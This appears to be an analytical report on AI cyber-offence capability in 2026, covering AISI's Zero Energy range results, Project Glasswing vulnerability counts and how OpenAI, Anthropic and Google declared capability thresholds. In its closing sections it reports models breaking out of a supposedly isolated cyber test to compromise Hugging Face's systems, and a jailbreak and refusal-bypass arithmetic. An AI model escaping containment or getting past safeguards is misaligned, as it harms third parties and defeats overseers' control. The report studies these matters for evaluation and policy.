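An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the model's median cost per run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A better comparison would be the time skilled people need to solve the range, like the 20 hours AISI estimates for The Last Ones.

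Both Astra models have solved Zero Energy every time since its first use, so only speed and cost separate their results. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less per solution. Speed and cost are imperfect measures of skill, because hours depend partly on how fast the company's servers run and dollars on what it charges. Token use is a better measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fitted within the limit of 100 million that AISI had set for The Last Ones.

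AISI also noted that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had never seen models do in its ranges. This behaviour is good evidence that they could handle unfamiliar problems. Its absence from earlier tests is harder to interpret, because a model can solve a range with a built-in attack route by finding and using known kinds of weakness. Some earlier models might have attempted original research if the range had required it. The transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs would be the best comparison, since Sol faced the same task.

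### The forecast that AISI missed

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. After the test, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI warned that at this rate models could become able to solve new ranges before their builders finish them.

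Under the trend AISI estimated in February, this was already likely for a range that was only slightly too hard for models when construction began. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they roughly double during five months of construction. To keep the range out of reach for another year after that, its builders would have to design attacks about twelve times as long as the best models could manage at the start. Builders who judge difficulty by current models will tend to aim too low, even if progress stays on trend.

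The models also took an easier test than the one AISI had forecast, because the network contained a configuration error that helped the attackers. The forecast's failure is therefore a little less informative than it seems. It is still significant, because AISI's staff had tested the earlier models themselves and had designed this range to last.

### What made the range easier than a real network

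AISI turned off OpenAI's public safeguards for all three models, so the results do not reflect public use. This doesn't affect the comparison between the models.

The lack of defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intrusions or responded to them. In a real company, a defender who noticed the attack could cut off the intruder's access. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours, which might give an alert team enough time to do so. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team. It also doesn't show that a model would be caught, because the models had no reason to hide.

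The range also lacked some technical protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows features because they worked badly in the range's nested virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Many network attacks rely on stolen credentials, so turning it off may have made the range noticeably easier. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they may have had holes that a company that installs updates promptly would have closed.

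The goal was also narrow, since a model only had to recover the administrator's password data. The test didn't measure whether the models could then find valuable documents, copy them out of the network, keep their access for weeks or disrupt the company's work, though an attacker with administrative control often could.

The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services, real users or old systems. This could have helped the models by giving them less to explore, but it also removed some of the usual ways in, since users can be tricked and neglected systems are often the easiest to attack. Many real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy in these respects, even though they have defenders.

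AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better supporting software, larger budgets or guidance from a skilled person might improve them. That is reasonable for the attack AISI tested. But the range had no defenders, and using more computation there would still give no evidence about how the models would perform in a defended one.

### How much the misconfiguration matters

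AISI misconfigured one of the range's routers, so a model could reach protected internal systems from its starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The model still had no login credentials. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the model started as if it were an intruder who had already gained a foothold in the network.

The mistake undermines any claim that the Astra models can break into a hardened company from the internet. They may be able to, but they did not need to here. RAND's tests provide a small example of how a head start can help. One AI model built on the progress a different model had made in a target system, which saved time and money.

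The mistake has less effect on the comparison with The Last Ones. That range also begins after the attacker has gained access, so the accidental foothold put the Astra models in a broadly similar starting position. They then had to get through stronger protections without a planted route. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, but the foothold doesn't offset these differences.

The mistake's effect on the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge because the press accounts don't state whether Sol had the same starting position. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* mentions the extra access only for the two Astra models. However, the fault was in the range's router, so Sol would have had the same opportunity if AISI ran it on the same version of the range. In that case, the misconfiguration alone can't explain why the Astra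 models succeeded.

Even on the same version, Sol may have missed the opening. The technical report, as Help Net Security quotes it, describes something that a model could take advantage of, which suggests that a model had to act to benefit from it. If the Astra models used the opening and Sol missed it, part of the difference between them comes from finding an accidental shortcut, which is a real skill for an attacker. But the gap on the rest of the attack would then be uncertain, because Sol would never have reached the part where the Astra models did most of their work.

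The mistake also weakens the claim that the range had no easy way through. AISI's own review failed to detect the router fault, according to Diario TI, so it may have missed other faults too. A review of a network's design can't catch every error made in building it. The Astra models solved the range 23 times between them. If they relied on the same fault each time, much as nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits used the same two flaws, those successes show that the models are reliable on this network but are much weaker evidence of how they would do on others.

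AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strictly and to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside. Running Sol again from both would be as useful as running the Astra models. If Astra fails from outside but succeeds from inside, its strength is in moving through a network it has already entered. If Sol succeeds from inside, much of the apparent jump came from getting into the network.

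### From no runs to every run

The change from no successes to a success in every run is too large to be luck, even on cautious estimates of the success rates. Suppose Sol also made twelve attempts. A model that fails all twelve could have a true success rate of up to about 22%, and one that succeeds in all eleven could have a rate as low as 76%.

The step may also be large when measured in months of progress. With a constant failure rate, going from 22% to 76% requires a time horizon about five and a half times as long, which would take more than eleven months at the February doubling time. If failures become more likely as an attack goes on (k = 1.5 in the curves described earlier), it would take just under eight months. GPT-6 Astra came out only about two months after Sol.

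That calculation compares two OpenAI models. It doesn't measure how far Astra is from the trend, because Claude Mythos 5 was ahead of Sol on Irregular's test of complete attacks. AISI also says that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If so, AISI's limits made the gap in ability between Sol and Astra look larger than it was.

Tests with many targets show a more gradual change. On the attack scenarios that Irregular used, Sol already succeeded nearly half as often as GPT-6 Astra, so it could evidently carry out some complete attacks even though it failed at Zero Energy. These results are compatible because Zero Energy is a single network with a single pass mark. As models improve, they start to succeed on different networks at different times, so the average over many networks rises gradually, while a test on one network shows either a sudden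 jump or no change.

Sol failed in every attempt, but a score for partial progress would show how close it came. It may have made no progress, taken over the corporate and management parts of the network but failed to get into the research systems, or found a workable route and run out of tokens. A forecaster would expect the next model to succeed in the last two cases, but would have little warning of a success in the first.

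Such a score is harder to design without a planted route, because the builders have no list of steps to count. They could still record achievements that any route would require or any attacker would value, such as the first internal machine under the model's control, the first administrator account, and control of each of the network's three parts. AISI could probably work these out from the records of Sol's runs. This scale would be coarser than the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but it would distinguish a model that failed at the last obstacle from one that made no progress.

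AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for these three OpenAI models, but it expects to test models from other developers. Mythos 5 would be particularly useful to test because Anthropic released it about three months before GPT-6 Astra. If it solves the range under the same conditions, models became able to do so at least that much earlier, and Astra was only the first that AISI observed solving it.

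## Evidence from real software

The people who build a test know which flaws it contains, so they can score a model against a known total. Real software has no known total, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or where they are. Outsiders can only count the flaws that people find. That number has risen steeply since April 2026, but it depends on how hard people search as well as on how skilled the model is.

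### The counts from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the programme's first results on 22 May, about six weeks after announcing it. About 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

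Anthropic gives no outside check of the partners' total, but it gives more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in that scan and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers from six independent security firms, and in a small number of cases Anthropic's own staff, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, and 1,094 of those to be high or critical. About nine in ten of the reviewed flaws were real, but the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

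Anthropic projects from these rates that the scan has already found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unreviewed reports are as good as the reviewed ones. Anthropic does not explain how it chose which reports to review first. If it started with the most convincing ones, the true number is lower.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic cites the industry convention of keeping a new flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update first. As a result, outsiders can check only a small share of the flaws.

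Few of the flaws have been fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, followed up on the figures in September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updates them for November.

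| Date in 2026 | Findings from the open-source scan | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

The last column mostly measures human work. Anthropic says developers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview, and that some have asked it to report bugs more slowly. The column's figures are probably also too low. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Either Anthropic has missed some patches, or many of the entries describe flaws that are still open or were found in other work.

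By October, Anthropic was giving a much larger figure. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 more. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. It includes flaws of every severity, so it is not comparable with the ten thousand serious flaws reported in May.

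### Why a spike in findings need not be a spike in skill

Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records by comparing the number of new high- or critical-severity CVE entries from 21 notable organisations with the 2025 average. The count was 142% above that average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow further because entries often appear some time after a vulnerability is discovered.

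CVE entries are an imperfect count of flaws. Mozilla put 316 internally reported Firefox bugs into three entries, and some other browser makers create no entries for bugs they find themselves. Even so, a rise this large across 21 organisations is hard to attribute to record-keeping.

The larger difficulty is that extra money would have increased the number of findings even if the model had been no better than its predecessor. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to that funding. More searchers would have had the same effect, and Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

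A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a program contains 1,000 unknown flaws. In one scan, an older model has a 2% chance of finding each of them, and a newer model has a 6% chance. If repeated scans are independent, the expected findings are:

| | One scan | Ten scans |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 183 |
| Newer model | 60 | 461 |

The older model finds nine times as many flaws in ten scans as in one, with no gain in skill. Comparing one scan by the older model with ten by the newer would show a 23-fold rise in flaws found, although the newer model is only three times as likely to find a given flaw in a single scan.

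The order of the scans can also hide an improvement. If developers fix all 461 flaws, the newer model's next scan will find about 32, roughly half as many as its first. A new model can therefore seem more skilled on code that nobody has searched this way before than on code that other tools have already searched.

To separate skill from effort, testers would have to run the old and new models on the same unpatched code, with the same supporting software and budget. Few of the reports on real software come close to meeting these conditions.

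### Firefox

Mozilla's figures are the most detailed from any partner. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs after a scan with Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 after a scan with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity and 11 as low.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the twelvefold increase to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. After Anthropic sent Mozilla the first set of bugs in February, Mozilla's engineers built their own system, which runs many copies of a model in parallel. Each copy searches one file and tests possible bugs by running code. The engineers developed the system with Opus 4.6, which by their account already found an impressive number of unknown flaws,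 including ways out of the browser's sandbox.

Firefox fixes from other sources also increased. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of these, and Mozilla's staff found roughly another 37 with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Together, these two sources accounted for more than twice the usual monthly total in 2025. Some of the outsiders probably used AI too, but people also seem to have been searching harder.

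Mozilla says Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't, and no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Although sceptics cite the second finding, a model can be dangerous without finding a new class of flaw, because elite researchers are scarce and a model that finds ordinary flaws at their level can run in thousands of copies.

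The model's logs also record many failed attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's more privileged part. Researchers had repeatedly escaped this way in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by making those objects unchangeable by default.

Mozilla says that a better model improves its whole system, from finding bugs to demonstrating them, but it gives no figures for different models on the same code. It is well placed to make that comparison. It could run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview through its current system, with equal budgets, on the last version of Firefox before the April fixes, and count how many of the flaws fixed in April each model finds.

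### Old and new models on the same code

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, ran a comparison of this kind before the launch. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the method. XBOW takes open-source web applications with known flaws, freezes them at the vulnerable version and lets each model attack a running copy. A model passes only if it demonstrates a working exploit for the flaw within 80 actions, such as running a script.

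Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was smaller. Mythos Preview was clearly the most accurate model for the same number of output tokens. But XBOW expected it to cost five times as much per token as an Opus model, and it was not the best for the same estimated running cost. Anthropic's May update quotes Ziegler's praise for the model's precision per token but leaves out the result on cost.

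Several cheap attempts by Opus 4.6 can replace one expensive attempt by Mythos Preview only if the flaws Opus 4.6 misses vary between attempts. If Opus 4.6 misses every flaw with the same probability m, five independent attempts miss it with probability m⁵, while one attempt by Mythos Preview misses it with probability 0.58m. The five attempts are then better whenever m is below about 87%. If Opus 4.6 finds some flaws every time and others never, repeating the attempts adds nothing. Real flaws are probably a mixture of the two. XBOW could show what the mixture is by publishing how many new flaws Opus 4.6 finds with each extra attempt.

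The test also requires a working exploit, so it measures discovery and exploitation together. The crash rates in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measure discovery more directly. According to Epoch AI's June analysis, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. It therefore failed about 39% less often, which is close to XBOW's result. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview, so the gap would probably have been wider against Opus 4.6. The crash rate may also understate the difference, because an attempt that causes one crash counts as much as one that finds ten flaws.

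### One finding in curl

The best-known contrary case is curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code by the AI model Mythos. Stenberg, curl's founder, never used the model himself, but someone with access ran it and sent him a report in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug.

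Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, and that he saw no evidence of a real advance over earlier tools. Other AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He added that those tools had easier bugs to find because they came first, and that curl is only one project. He also praised the rest of the report, which described about twenty bugs with barely any false positives.

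Epoch AI interprets the result as a sign that earlier models had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but curl still had other flaws. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for one release. Some may have been reported before the scan. But if most came later, the scan missed flaws that other people, many of them using AI, found within weeks. This weakens the argument that curl was too clean to be a fair test. It doesn't show that the other tools were better, because many researchers working over several weeks searched far more than one scan did.

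The project's later results show how much the number of vulnerabilities depends on the definition used. In November, Stenberg wrote that 41 of 45 findings from Anthropic's open-source scanner were real problems, but trivial ones, and that he might reconsider taking part. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that of 34 published curl findings, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Both accounts can be true because a real bug may be no use to an attacker. By then, Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings overall were true positives. VulnCheck questions how that figure treats the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

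### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argues that much of the skill demonstrated in April was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models excerpts of code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight models tested recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

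Recognising a flaw in an isolated function is much easier than finding it in a whole program. This test gave the models the code to examine and explained where the dangerous data came from. The question also suggested that a flaw was likely, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored full marks on the FreeBSD flaw. After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed six models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. Three of them said every time that it was still vulnerable, and only one was right every time.

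False alarms matter more as a model searches more code. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 source files. A model that wrongly flags half of them produces 17,500 false alarms, and even one that wrongly flags 1% produces 350. Someone has to check every flagged file to find the few real flaws.

Fort accepts that the first experiment did not test discovery in a whole codebase. For *System Over Model*, he built a simple scanner that shows every file to a cheap model and then has the model review its own findings several times. OpenAI's smallest model found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs when given the complete file, and never reported it in the corrected version. Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review, and he examined the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer had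 confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote. All the experiments cost less than $100 in total model fees.

This test is better evidence than the first because nobody told the model which files had flaws. It supports the view that some of the findings since April came from people searching code that older models could have searched. However, Fort had tuned the scanner's instructions to memory errors in C code, the class that includes the FreeBSD flaw. He does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, and he thinks the scanner would miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full product has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

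Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full product found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there. Mythos Preview had therefore missed some flaws, but a second scan might have found them, so the result doesn't rank the two systems. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model.

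### Clear for exploits, unclear for discovery

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is uncertain. The exploit benchmarks support the first conclusion well. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so there was more room for a jump in exploitation.

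Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws depends on whether the budget is measured in actions or money. For the same number of actions, it missed about 40% fewer flaws than an Opus model in XBOW's test, and the OSS-Fuzz result is similar. For the same money, XBOW found no lead. The evidence so far suggests a moderate gain in discovery per attempt but has not shown a gain per dollar. Some Glasswing partners reported tenfold increases, which are far larger than these results, so much of that rise probably came from better supporting software and more searching.

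Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. The evidence for fewer false alarms is good. Cloudflare and Stenberg both noticed the improvement, and in XBOW's tests on the Chromium browser, the model found more real bugs with fewer false positives than earlier models. The evidence on severity is mixed. Anthropic's reviewers rejected many of the model's high severity ratings, and Ziegler writes that it tends to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

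Fewer false alarms can greatly increase the number of flaws a team confirms, even if the model finds no more of them. A team with time to check 100 reports a month will confirm 90 flaws if nine in ten reports are right, but only 30 if three in ten are. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so the jump in exploit development could have increased the number of confirmed flaws even if the model got no better at spotting them.

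An attacker must both find flaws and exploit them. If older models could already find many flaws but seldom exploit them, attackers were limited by exploitation, and a jump in that skill alone would be enough to cross a threshold. So far, VulnCheck has identified only two of the 442 catalogue entries as exploited in real attacks. That is weak evidence of safety, because defenders learned of these flaws first and Anthropic had restricted access to the model. Models also reached real systems during tests in 2026, which shows that their skills work outside simulations. But older models didn't attempt the same targets, so the tests don't measure how much those skills had grown.

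## How developers decided that a threshold had been crossed

In 2026, the company that made a model was usually the first to declare that the model had crossed a cyber threshold. OpenAI had written rules for the decision, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a comparable rule for cyber. These declarations were judgements that company leaders made from incomplete tests, and their dates depended on how much proof the leaders required.

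### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route.

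In cybersecurity, a model can reach either level in two ways:

| Level | One way to reach it | The other way | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
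| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

None of these definitions contains a number. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset pass marks, but a pass only indicates that a model may have reached a level. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper testing, such as attacks led by human experts. The group makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has reached a level as a "holistic judgment" on all the available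 evidence.

OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound, because the same model may later perform better with better tools, so a success is more informative than a failure.

The rule was least complete at the top level, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a model at that level. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

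### High as a precaution

OpenAI had decided that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, but it expected other models to cross it "in the near future". On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

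Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model less carefully, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. His wording means that the capability is present, while the company's statement means only that nobody had shown it to be absent.

The safeguards were the same either way. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills.

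One working attack on a hardened target proves that a model can carry out such an attack. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because a longer run or a better prompt might have succeeded, as AISI pointed out about GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. A developer therefore has to decide whether to wait until it has shown that a model has the capability or to act as soon as it can't rule the capability out.

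The choice can greatly change the date on which a threshold counts as crossed. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate against some kind of hardened target, and a tester who wants 95% confidence tries each new model once on each of ten such targets. Nine or more successes are enough to show that a model is above the threshold, and one or none is enough to show that it is below. Two to eight successes are not enough to show either.

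If time horizons also double every four months and the failure rate is constant within a task, the expected number of successes reaches two about five months before the true crossing and nine about eleven months after it. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out the capability would therefore announce the crossing about sixteen months before one that waits for proof, even with the same models and test. With a hundred targets, the gap would be only about three months.

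A precautionary announcement therefore depends on the quality of the tests as well as the skill of the model. A developer whose tests are all saturated, or too few, can rule out very little and should announce early. This is a reasonable way to handle risk, but it makes the announcements poor data for a trend. OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels appear to be almost seven months apart if the gap is measured from 5 February, when it announced High as a precaution, to 1 September, when it declared Astra Critical based on a finding. The gap between the precautionary dates for the two levels is six months.

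### Astra, from August to September

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

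In a separate failure in July, some of OpenAI's other models had broken out of a cyber test that the company believed was isolated and had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

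OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. This finding came 25 days after the precaution, and OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and additional tests.

That evidence included Astra's ExploitBench score of 100%, which OpenAI did publish. Because the model might have learned from public write-ups of the flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again ran its own code far more often than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. Human experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary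 account to full control.

This is good evidence that Astra could write new exploits for well-defended software. It is weaker evidence that Astra met the rule as written, which requires such exploits in "many" critical systems and at every level of severity. OpenAI does not name the browser or the operating system, or say how many attempts there were or how much the experts helped. The rule also requires a model to work "without human intervention", but Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Her description would also fit a model that needs guidance at a few steps, which would not meet the rule.

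OpenAI may therefore have declared the crossing somewhat early, which is safer than declaring it late. It published no comparable evidence that day for the second way of reaching Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack from start to finish. AISI's Zero Energy results provided some evidence for this in December, although that range has limits.

OpenAI's actions fit awkwardly with its promise to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards. It never stopped all work on Astra, continuing smaller-scale training and restarting the large run before it designated the model Critical. One can defend this because OpenAI had introduced new security requirements by then, and since 7 August it had been applying the extra safeguards that its framework requires for models "forecasted to reach" Critical.

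OpenAI has described particular controls, but these posts contain no general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. On 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework. A promise to halt is weaker than it first appears if it lasts only until the company has written its own conditions for continuing. OpenAI also made the designation only when it judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so the 1 September date may reflect the state of the safeguards as much as the model's abilities.

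### Anthropic and Project Glasswing

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting zero-days too dangerous for general release, and gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. It did not present this restriction as something the policy required.

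Because Anthropic had no formal threshold, it could restrict Mythos Preview without first showing that the model met a definition. Its response was stricter than OpenAI's response to Astra five months later, since ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview at all. But no rule required Anthropic to do this, or to do it again. Outsiders also could not tell in advance what would lead Anthropic to withhold a later model, or which safeguards would be enough to release it. A company under more commercial pressure could have released the model with the same results without breaking a published rule.

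*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department directive, imposed in June, that required a licence for any foreign person to use two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

A jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, reportedly triggered the directive. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), it essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".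 Its conditions for doing so included reporting malicious activity.

The dispute was partly about the baseline. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what free tools offer does little harm, however advanced the model is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much capability they add, how broad the gain is, and how easily attackers could discover and weaponize them. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time with comparable supporting software. The scale is still a draft, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to debate.

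### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. For cyber, the level is roughly the point at which a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber but had not reached the critical level, and said it was preparing a response.

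An alert threshold, set below the critical level, lets a developer announce that a model is getting close before it can tell whether the model has crossed the critical level. The length of the warning depends on how fast models improve. If the alert threshold is set at half the critical level's time horizon, the warning lasts one doubling time, or 4.7 months by AISI's February estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend, and a model that far ahead could pass both thresholds at once.

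### What followed from each decision

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer's finding | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High not ruled out | Release with refusals, monitoring and rerouting |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No cyber threshold cited | Access for selected organisations only |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out | Pause in internal work that did not meet new controls |
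| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Plan for release, with advanced cyber work limited to a few testers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Access for selected, vetted customers |

The last two rows show that a Critical rating does not determine how a developer responds. OpenAI sells Astra, a general model, widely and controls it mainly by training it to refuse advanced cyber requests. It controls GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, mainly by limiting who may use it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes the model as available only to some customers in OpenAI's programme for authorised tasks such as penetration testing.

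Refusals let the most people benefit from a model, but attackers can sometimes get past them. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch such attackers, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. These safeguards also stop legitimate users. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

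Restricting access avoids most of this, but it also means choosing who can use the model to defend themselves. A large software company in Project Glasswing can search its own code with Mythos Preview, while a hospital outside the project can benefit only if a supplier in the project fixes something and the hospital installs the update.

Pausing development addresses a different danger, which is that a model could cause harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Neither refusing customers' requests nor limiting access to approved users would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI responded by strengthening the isolation of its research systems and automatically monitoring its models' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses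 roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, a considerable amount for a company that is always short of chips.

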